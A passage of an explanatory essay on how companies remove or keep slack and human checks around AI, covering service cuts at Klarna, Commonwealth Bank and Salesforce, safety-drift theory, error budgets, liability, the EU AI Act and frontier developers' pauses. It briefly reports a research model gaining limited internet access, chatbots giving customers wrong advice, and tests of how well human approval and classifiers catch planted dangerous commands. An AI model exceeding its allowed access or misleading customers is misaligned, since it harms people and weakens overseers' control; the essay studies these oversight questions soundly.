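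Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge. Siemiatkowski denies that anybody was laid off. In a February 2026 interview covered by CX Dive, he said that Klarna used fewer outsourced agents, and that those it stopped using moved to other work at the firms that employed them. Klarna lost these agents' knowledge of its customers either way, so the distinction makes little difference to its slack.

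Klarna's return to hiring was also smaller than many headlines suggested. The company began recruiting remote workers who choose their own hours, which Siemiatkowski calls an "Uber type" arrangement. A spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* called the pilot a small test that did not signal a reversal. By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting its own customers for this work. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a two-tier plan, with AI for basic service and people for what Siemiatkowski calls the VIP experience. Siemiatkowski says satisfaction with the new recruits is "through the roof", but gives no number.

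Recruiting customers may shorten training because they already know what using Klarna is like, but they still have to learn how the company handles a disputed payment internally. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* questions whether gig work suits the complex cases that AI leaves to people. Gig workers could handle surges well if enough of them choose to log in, but they could be worse at recognizing a rare fault that a full-time employee has seen before.

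### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Lost slack is easier to see at Commonwealth Bank, although only 45 jobs were involved. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut these customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot. It justified the cuts by saying that technology helped customers faster, partly by automating simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank said that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

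The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disagreed. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for refusing to disclose call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

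Both claims about call volumes could be true. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week that people would otherwise have answered, while something else pushed the total up by more. Even so, the bot's effect was small. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) puts the contact centre's load at about 50,000 calls a day, so 2,000 a week is less than 1 percent. Information Age reports 2,400 contact centre staff, so the 45 jobs the bank planned to cut were almost 2 percent. The two totals come from different years and some of the staff may not answer phones, but the bank seems to have planned a larger cut in staff than the bot's effect on calls could justify. If the bot took the simple calls, which are presumably also the shortest, it saved an even smaller share of staff time than its share of calls suggests.

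The cuts probably didn't cause the overtime, which seems to have begun before any of the 45 had left. The overtime suggests that the team had no ordinary spare capacity left when management decided it had too many people. Putting team leaders on the phones also takes them away from supervising and from looking for patterns in complaints. According to the union, management admitted that it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. An employer can cover a week's surge with overtime but needs enough staff to handle one that lasts for months. The union has an obvious interest in this account, and neither side published call records or waiting times, but the bank's retreat makes it more credible.

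By mid-2026 the bank had a new service platform, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million conversations a month. Tarre reports the bank's figure that 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations in May were resolved within that channel. If staff handle all the others, a fall of ten percentage points in that rate would increase their workload by about 65 percent. When a customer's language suggests vulnerability, the platform transfers the conversation and its context to a specialist. This planned handoff protects customers as long as enough specialists are available.

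The bank has kept cutting jobs in other areas. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 jobs cut during 2026, many of them in technology. The bank says that over 500 of those affected have moved into other roles there. Moving people keeps some of their knowledge available, but a former call handler now in another department can't answer phones at an hour's notice unless someone has planned for it.

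### Salesforce

Salesforce, an American business software company, made the largest cut of the three and has the best case that it maintained quality. In September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said that he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025) reports that customers were having as many interactions as before, but that AI agents handled half of them. Briefly's *4,000 Salesforce customer service jobs cut due to AI* quotes Benioff as saying that AI and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with satisfaction scores "about the same".

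The company's own statement is a little different. In Oneindia's *Salesforce Layoffs*, a spokesperson says that support cases had declined, that Salesforce no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into other areas. Perhaps a "case" is a problem that reaches an engineer, which would explain how cases fell while interactions stayed level. The spokesperson doesn't say how most of the 4,000 left.

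Salesforce does not seem to have cut as many staff as it could. It kept 56 percent of the staff for 50 percent of the conversations, so each person now handles about a tenth fewer conversations than before. The difference could be spare capacity, or the remaining conversations could take longer because AI handles the easy ones.

Equal satisfaction scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If AI gets the easier questions, it should score higher than people do, so a tie could mean that it answers the same question worse than a person would. Like StrongDM's satisfaction score, the average could also hide rare but severe failures. If 1 percent of the AI's 1.5 million conversations, or 15,000, went so badly that customers rated them 1 out of 5 instead of 4.5, the average would fall by only 0.035.

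Salesforce also sells the AI product it credits with the savings, so it has a commercial reason to report success. None of these accounts describes a reversal or a serious service failure. But they date from 2025, and a reserve can look unnecessary for years if nobody has to use it. If the AI agents stopped working for a day, 5,000 people would have to handle the conversations that 9,000 used to handle.

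The reserve of human staff is also valuable for work outside customer conversations. In a Salesforce profile, an employee describes passing feedback from support engineers to the people who plan the company's products. When AI handles half of the conversations, half of that feedback exists only in transcripts. Software can search the transcripts for recurring complaints more thoroughly than an engineer could recall them, but someone has to set up the search and act on the results.

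### What rehiring shows about rebuilding

Surveys suggest that many companies regret such cuts, but the numbers vary too much to be very useful. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarizes a survey of 600 human resources staff by Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work. More than half of the companies that had made AI-related cuts began rehiring within six months, and about 68 percent restored at least a quarter of the jobs. Huxiu also cites a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, which found that only 32 percent of companies had restored the same or similar roles. Both firms earn money when people change jobs. Bussewitz concludes that it is hard to know how common these reversals are.

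In a Careerminds survey, 54.6 percent of companies said the cuts had not been worthwhile because AI needed more human supervision than they had expected. That reason has more to do with slack than with poor answers. However, the survey covers all kinds of work, and "supervision" could mean anything from checking every answer to keeping an expert on call.

Companies that rehire within six months have refilled the positions but have not necessarily rebuilt the reserve. Forrester expects companies to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, according to Huxiu, but partly by hiring abroad or at lower pay, and a cheaper replacement may lack the knowledge that made the original employee useful. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, Bussewitz reports. It could do this because there were still people with the right experience, some of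 them already at the company.

After layoffs, a company can also lose people it meant to keep. Syndio, which makes software for pay decisions, laid off a group of employees in May 2026, including a labor economist who had been there for five years. Its chief executive assumed that the rest would stay because the job market was weak. Over the next few months, Huxiu reports, some of the employees the company most wanted to keep resigned. In August, Syndio reopened positions and rehired the economist.

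### Slack that AI adds

A chatbot is a kind of spare capacity, and for common questions it is better than people. If the shop's customers send three times as many "where is my parcel?" messages before Christmas, a working bot can answer them all at once, even at midnight, while a team of ten would be days behind. But people are still better at handling problems nobody expected. A company that replaces staff with a bot may therefore cope better with the usual December rush but worse with an unexpected problem, such as a change to the tracking numbers.

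AI can also enlarge the reserve by helping staff work faster. Commonwealth Bank's platform summarizes conversations for its specialists and suggests answers and policies, and Leggett thinks that some of the savings from AI in customer service come from people working faster. If this kind of help allowed each employee at the online shop to handle 48 chats a day instead of 40, the team of ten could handle all 450 chats on the day of the fault without overtime. But if the shop used the gain to reduce the team to eight, they could handle only 384 chats, fewer than the 400 that the original ten could handle without AI.

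Faster work doesn't necessarily give people more spare time either. Roytburg cites ActivTrak, a maker of workplace monitoring software, which analyzed 164,000 workers. After adopting AI tools, workers spent more than twice as long on email and messaging, and their uninterrupted working time fell by 9 percent. The sample wasn't limited to customer service staff and may not have included any, but an employee with less uninterrupted time is less likely to notice that ten complaints have the same cause.

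### Harm that stays out of the figures

The failures at Knight Capital and Amazon did their damage within minutes or hours, but failures in customer service tend to affect one person at a time. Suppose the shop's bot tells customers that they have 14 days to return a purchase when the policy allows 30, and three people a day give up on a $40 refund. After a year, about 1,100 customers have lost a total of about $44,000. The customers bear this loss rather than the shop, and no single customer can see the pattern.

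The shop's own measures might even improve, because chats are short, customers don't write again, and refunds fall. A drop in repeat inquiries, such as Klarna reported, can mean that the assistant solved the problem or that the customer stopped trying. Mitchell warns that service teams often rely too much on "containment" and "deflection", which measure how many contacts never reach a person. Both measures improve when the shop stops customers from reaching human staff.

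A company could find this harm by calling a random sample of customers whose chats the bot closed and asking whether they got what they were owed. It could also send in test customers with problems whose correct answers it knows, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and record how many reach a person when the bot fails. Either method requires employees who know the right answers.

Most service errors spread slowly, so a company has more time to correct them than Knight had. If it discovers the wrong return policy in March, it can still repay everyone it turned away in January. But a bank customer reporting a fraud in progress may lose the money within minutes, so an hour on hold can do as much damage as a wrong answer.

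## Incentives that remove slack and incentives that keep it

When the online shop's bot misstates the return policy, customers lose their refunds and the shop keeps the money, so the shop has little financial reason to pay somebody to catch the mistake. Knight Capital, by contrast, bore its entire loss but did not know its controls would fail. Whether a company keeps a check therefore depends on who pays for the harm and on what it believes about the danger and the check.

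### When a check pays for itself

A company that counts only its own money gains from a check when

chance of harm × share of harm caught × loss the company bears > cost of the check

Suppose an agent asks one of the shop's developers to approve a command. One such command in 10,000 would cause a loss of $200,000, so the expected loss is $20 per command. Reading the prompt takes 15 seconds, which costs $0.42 at $100 an hour. The stakes are invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

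| Check | Share caught | Value if the shop bears the whole loss | Value if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval alone | 13.6% | $2.72 | $0.27 |
| Automatic classifier alone | 89% | $17.80 | $1.78 |
| Human approval added to the classifier | 0.6% more | $0.11 | $0.01 |

If the shop bears the whole loss, even the weak human check is worth more than six times its cost. If customers bear nine-tenths of the loss, the check is worth only $0.27 to the shop, less than it costs, so the shop drops it. The shop then gains 15 cents per command, while its customers lose protection worth $2.45. With the loss split the same way, a check that catches 89 percent is worth $1.78 to the shop, so the shop would keep it if it cost the same.

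Liability and the quality of the check can therefore partly make up for each other. At a cost of $0.42, the human check is worth keeping only if the shop bears at least 15 percent of the loss, but the better check is worth keeping if the shop bears as little as 2.4 percent. Once the classifier is running, even full liability doesn't justify spending 15 seconds on a human prompt unless the possible loss is much larger. At $2 million, the prompt would be worth $1.14, so the shop should keep it.

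The rule applies to whoever makes the decision, which may not be the company. A developer who clicks "yes" saves the 15 seconds but bears almost none of the $200,000 loss. Amazon lost millions of orders on 5 March, yet an engineer there had been able to skip the approval process. A small company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A startup with only $20,000 bears at most a tenth of a $200,000 loss, regardless of its legal liability.

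The chance of harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is disastrous, a developer who has answered 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of never having seen a disastrous one. If that developer concludes the chance is 1 in 100,000, the human check seems worth only $0.27, even under full liability. Research on accidents helps explain why whole organizations make this kind of mistake.

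### Drift toward the boundary of safe operation

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes everyday work as moving within three boundaries. Past one, the organization loses too much money; past another, staff have more work than they will accept; and past the last, there are accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to work to stay away from the second. Both tend to move the work toward accidents. People run into the limits on money and effort every week, but they may learn where the accident boundary was only by crossing it. Layers of protection make that boundary harder to see, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

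Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes how maintenance intervals lengthened before the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The plane crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in its tail wore out. In the 1960s, the manufacturer had recommended greasing this assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991, 1,600 by 1994 and about 2,550 from 1996. The airline also extended the interval between wear measurements from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Nobody broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer measurement intervals.

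Dekker traces this to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can measure the time and money it saves by greasing a part less often, but it can't easily measure how much safety it gave up, and each safe landing seems to confirm the decision. A longer interval can be reasonable, since the original may have been too cautious. Records of wear could have shown whether it was, but nobody required the technicians to keep them.

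The allow-rules in Claude Code fit this account of drift best among the agent cases. Each rule removes a prompt that has become annoying, and the share of users with such rules kept growing. Drift poorly describes StrongDM, which banned human review outright, and Commonwealth Bank, which announced its 45 job cuts at once. An announced decision gives people something to oppose, as the bank's union did, but software companies don't hold meetings to discuss each new allow-rule.

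Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation visible and teach people to work near it, because campaigns for more careful work have to counter the same pressures every day. The shop could display its spare database connections, but it has no comparable measure of how close an agent is to misreading a contract.

### Normalization of deviance

In Rasmussen's account, people don't see the danger growing, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an organization that saw it and came to accept it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttles still returned safely, and the organization gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her findings count against treating the decision rule as a description of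 how managers think, because she found no one who knowingly traded lives for a schedule. The managers believed the launch was safe, partly because earlier launches had succeeded.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to the companies that build frontier models. They identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait.
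- Past success looks like evidence of safety.
- The division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Similarly, AI developers write, conduct and enforce most of their own safety tests.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and complained that products came first, and to companies that revised their safety policies. They acknowledge that the same events would fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. Their three historical cases can't show how often normalization ends in disaster, because they chose cases that investigators had documented thoroughly after accidents. They propose a more informative test, which would compare the dates of policy changes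 with the dates of new safety findings and rivals' releases. Changes that follow safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow a rival's release would suggest normalization.

For deployed agents, the skipped approval at Amazon is the most likely example. If engineers had often skipped the process without consequences, skipping it could have become normal, but Amazon hasn't published how often they did. Knight's 97 unread emails fit less well. The warnings never reached anyone whose job was to act on them, which is closer to the third mechanism than to staff examining warnings and deciding they were harmless.

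Barkett and colleagues recommend that staged releases require positive evidence of safety before each stage, and that someone outside the management chain pushing for the release be able to stop it. Many rollouts advance automatically unless an alarm sounds, so a broken alarm looks the same as a safe release. Their proposal would have helped with Knight's installation only if the evidence included a comparison of all eight servers, since the faulty one caused no problems until the market opened.

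### Why prevention earns little credit

People can neglect maintenance even when they all know it is useful. Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Moving an hour from maintenance to production raises output immediately, while the damage appears later and may look like somebody else's fault. As equipment or skills decline, people have to work harder to meet the same target, which leaves them less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

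Suppose the shop's engineers spend 80 hours a week on new features and 20 on repairing tests and removing old code. Their manager moves all 100 hours to features, and output rises by 25 percent. If each week without maintenance makes an hour of work 1 percent less productive, output stays above its old level for about 22 weeks, and the manager looks successful during that time. If a successor then restores the 20 hours of maintenance, output immediately drops to 20 percent below where it started, and the successor may well fail to persuade others to continue it.

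Repenning and Sterman also found that managers tend to blame workers' attitudes for disappointing output. They respond with more pressure, which leads workers to take more shortcuts, and the short-lived gains seem to confirm the managers' view.

Commonwealth Bank's response to rising call volumes resembles the start of such a trap, because putting team leaders on the phones added capacity immediately but reduced supervision. OpenAI's small coding team did the opposite when its engineers set aside every Friday to clean up poor code. Their output was high enough that nobody seems to have faulted them for it.

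In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, Majors (2026) describes a conference speaker who talked about projects finished in weeks with AI. Others in the audience wanted to show the recording to engineers who resisted shipping code they hadn't read. But several of the speaker's colleagues told Majors that the projects had left a mess, and that some teams were still cleaning up months later. The story illustrates how the speaker could get public credit for the projects while colleagues made repairs that the audience didn't see. It is a single second-hand account, however, and Majors co-founded a company that sells monitoring software.

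Prevention becomes easier to fund after a visible failure, as Amazon's 90-day reset showed. Keeping slack between failures requires incentives that work when nothing has gone wrong recently.

### High reliability organizations

Some organizations reward people for stopping work. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land aircraft at short intervals on a crowded deck. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck could suspend operations without asking a superior, and faced no punishment for a false alarm. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck of the *Carl Vinson*. The crew redirected airborne planes to land bases until it found the tool, and the seaman received a formal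 commendation the next day.

The commendation directly addresses the problem of credit because it made visible an accident that never happened. But a navy doesn't compete for customers on speed, and taxpayers fund the extra crew. A good safety record can also be misleading. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found a series of close calls in the US nuclear weapons program, which had seemed highly reliable.

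A company could borrow the practice by praising an engineer who halts an agent's rollout for what turns out to be nothing. There is no good evidence yet that companies with this kind of culture have fewer agent failures. People who are encouraged to report problems might also leave out the most important ones. The mechanics who greased the Alaska jet worked at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through small panels. Dekker points out that they would have had no reason to report this as an incident, because the job was always done that way. A developer is similarly unlikely to report letting an agent run any Python program.

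### Error budgets

Software operations teams have a more formal way to settle arguments over speed and safety, which Google engineers describe in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). A team first agrees on a target, such as keeping its service available 99.9 percent of the time. The remaining 0.1 percent, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is its error budget. The team can release changes as fast as it likes until it uses up the budget. Then it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. This gives developers their own reason to care about outages, because an outage can delay their next feature.

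*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends this to the decisions that agents make. The budget is (1 − *s*) × *N*, where *N* is the number of decisions and *s* is the target share of good ones. The company gives its agents more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and returns work to people as it runs down. With 10,000 refunds a month and a target of 99.5 percent, the shop could tolerate 50 wrong refunds a month. It might let the agent issue refunds without approval until 25 had been wrong, then have a person approve those above $100, and after 50 have a person approve all of them.

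The error budget counts only the errors the shop finds. If the agent makes 60 wrong refunds and reviewers find only 20, the shop appears to be within its budget. If it then cuts reviewers, it finds even fewer errors and seems to have a reason to give the agent more freedom. A random sample, checked by people whose funding doesn't depend on the result, would make the undercount harder to miss.

A budget that counts every error equally can hide a rare disaster, as StrongDM's satisfaction score can. The shop would need a separate rule for actions such as deleting a customer database, because it should not plan for even one deletion a year. Even for ordinary errors, the budget preserves only the slack that the target requires. After an unusually reliable month, a team may treat the unused budget as permission to take risks.

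Error budgets have long been used in software operations, but there is little evidence on how well they work for agents. Telukunta and colleagues classified documented failures, compared 22 tools and scored 35 public deployments, but did not test whether a budget reduces harm. All 35 deployments fell into the lowest of five maturity bands. The score gives most of its weight to a deployment's weakest area, so a company could do well in the other areas and still fall into the lowest band.

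### Audits, contracts and insurance

Accountants have long separated duties, so that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of US listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors test those controls at the larger ones. An auditor may pick a sample of changes to a payment system and check that someone other than the developer approved each one. A company that drops the approval is then fairly certain to have a problem at the next audit, whereas the accident it might have prevented may never happen.

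This is a strong incentive to keep a record of approval but a weaker incentive to review carefully, since a hurried approval looks the same in the log as a careful one. If a developer directs both the agent that writes the code and the agent that approves it, the log may show two names even though one person controls both. Auditors could learn more by testing whether reviewers catch faulty changes.

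A contract can shift a loss onto the company best able to prevent it, or protect that company from it. Suppose the shop rents its agent from a supplier for $20,000 a year, and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. The supplier then bears at most a tenth of a $200,000 loss, like the startup with little money. A large customer could insist on a higher limit, or on human approval for certain actions. Contracts become harder to write when agents from several organizations deal with each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a company can then control only part of the system, and that misaligned incentives between the organizations create new failures. For example, the shop can make its own agent wait, but needs an agreement with the courier before the courier's agent will have to wait too.

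Courts can also make a company pay for a loss it caused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares and ordered it to pay about C$812. But few people will go to a tribunal over a sum like that. If one in 100 misled customers makes a claim, the company pays for only about 1 percent of the harm.

Insurance weakens the incentive to keep a check unless the insurer rewards it. Suppose the shop's agents run 10,000 of the risky commands a year, and an insurer pays all but the first $20,000 of each loss. Human approval costs the shop about $4,200 a year and reduces its own expected losses by only $2,720, so the shop drops it. But approval would also save the insurer an expected $24,480 a year in claims. If the insurer offered a $1,500 discount for keeping approval, both would be better off.

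However, the insurer has to know that the check works, or it will give discounts for checks that exist only on paper. It could stage trials, as Bunn proposed for guards. It also needs a history of losses, which is hard to build when companies change models every few months. Insurers do not appear to have published claims data that would show whether insured companies keep more effective checks on their agents.

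### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

A legal duty can keep a check in place even when the company gains nothing from it. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing each system can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

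As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

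The exemption gives companies a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid large changes. Avoiding them may be difficult for developers of agents, who often replace the underlying model. How difficult will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

Lawmakers justified the postponement by saying that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Economic pressure also played a part. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters presented the changes as protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo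 thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the amendment mostly bought time. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to all companies using AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Even when Article 14 applies, it may preserve only nominal checks, since it doesn't say what share of errors the human overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of overreliance. A provider can warn users about overreliance and supply a stop button, but the warning won't help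 much if the employer expects 200 approvals in a morning.

Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to most of the agents in the earlier cases. A coding agent that changes a checkout page isn't high-risk under the Act, and neither is a bot that answers questions about parcels. An agent that decides whether a Klarna customer gets credit could be high-risk.

Laws already in force are better evidence. The US market access rule banned unchecked orders at every broker, although Knight's compliance was superficial. In agent deployments, Anthropic still makes manual approval the default for organizations that use its configuration for US health data. In Cleanlab's survey, regulated companies were more likely than others to be planning oversight features such as approvals. These examples suggest that legal duties can influence whether a company keeps a human check on its agents. However, regulated companies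 may also be more cautious for other reasons, and the examples don't show how many errors their reviewers catch.

### Companies' plans for human approval

A survey from the summer of 2026 suggests that companies were becoming less willing to give up human approval. Plumb (2026) reports the results for the technology publication VentureBeat in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share already allowing some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or building toward this within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

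The samples were small, and VentureBeat did not question the same group twice. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations that deploy agents. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence, a site that summarizes business news. Both groups were readers and panel members who chose to take part. If the samples had been random, and the same share of July respondents had worked at organizations that deploy agents, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 32 percentage points. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, but the fall was even larger among respondents with that authority, from 88 to 61 percent.

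July's figure may have been unusually high. An earlier round with 157 enterprises, which Machine Learning Times republished, found that two-thirds allowed such changes or were building toward them. The August figure was lower whether that share covers all respondents (47 percent in August) or only those with agents (56 percent).

The 56 percent also combines the 32 percent that already allowed unreviewed changes in specific low-risk cases with the 24 percent that were only building toward doing so. If a company in the second group abandons its plan, it keeps an existing check rather than restoring one it had removed.

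Experience of failure may explain the change. In August, 61 percent of respondents who test agents before release said that at least one agent had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. But Renascence reports that in July, companies with such failures were moving faster than others to remove human approval. Perhaps the companies that deploy the most agents have both more failures and more automation. Plumb does not claim to know the cause. Spending priorities hardly changed, with 30 percent of respondents in August expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31 percent in July.

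Companies do withdraw agents that cause trouble. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. In the survey, 74 percent of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent, most often because it exposed customer data. The figure was 81 percent among companies with the most mature governance. Good governance may help a company notice a problem and act on it, or companies may have improved their governance because an agent had failed. Either way, a rollback limits harm only after some customers have used the faulty agent.

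### Delays that AI developers impose on themselves

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers accepted delays that no regulator had required. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

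OpenAI's pause looks like learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because it followed new information about safety. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it an unusual example of slack added before a failure. It is too early to say whether either company would keep such delays if a rival gained from them, because OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November.

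How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what its competitors do. If every developer waits six weeks, their relative positions stay much the same, as traders' positions do when an exchange delays every order equally. If only one waits, it may lose customers and researchers to the others, and the dangerous model may arrive almost as soon. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic could still benefit if it uses the six weeks to improve its own security.

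Amodei proposes a law under which every frontier developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law could keep the delay from putting a developer at a disadvantage by applying it to rivals too, much as the market access rule did for brokers. It would need to cover developers abroad, or at least those close enough to catch up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to their own advantage. The details of any law should address that objection, because large developers can pay for outside tests and withstand long waits more easily than small ones.

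Without a law requiring them, some of these measures should be easier to sustain than others. A company that waits six weeks gives up about as much the tenth time as the first. OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such a system is expensive mainly to build and barely slows everyday work, so a company under pressure would save little by removing it.
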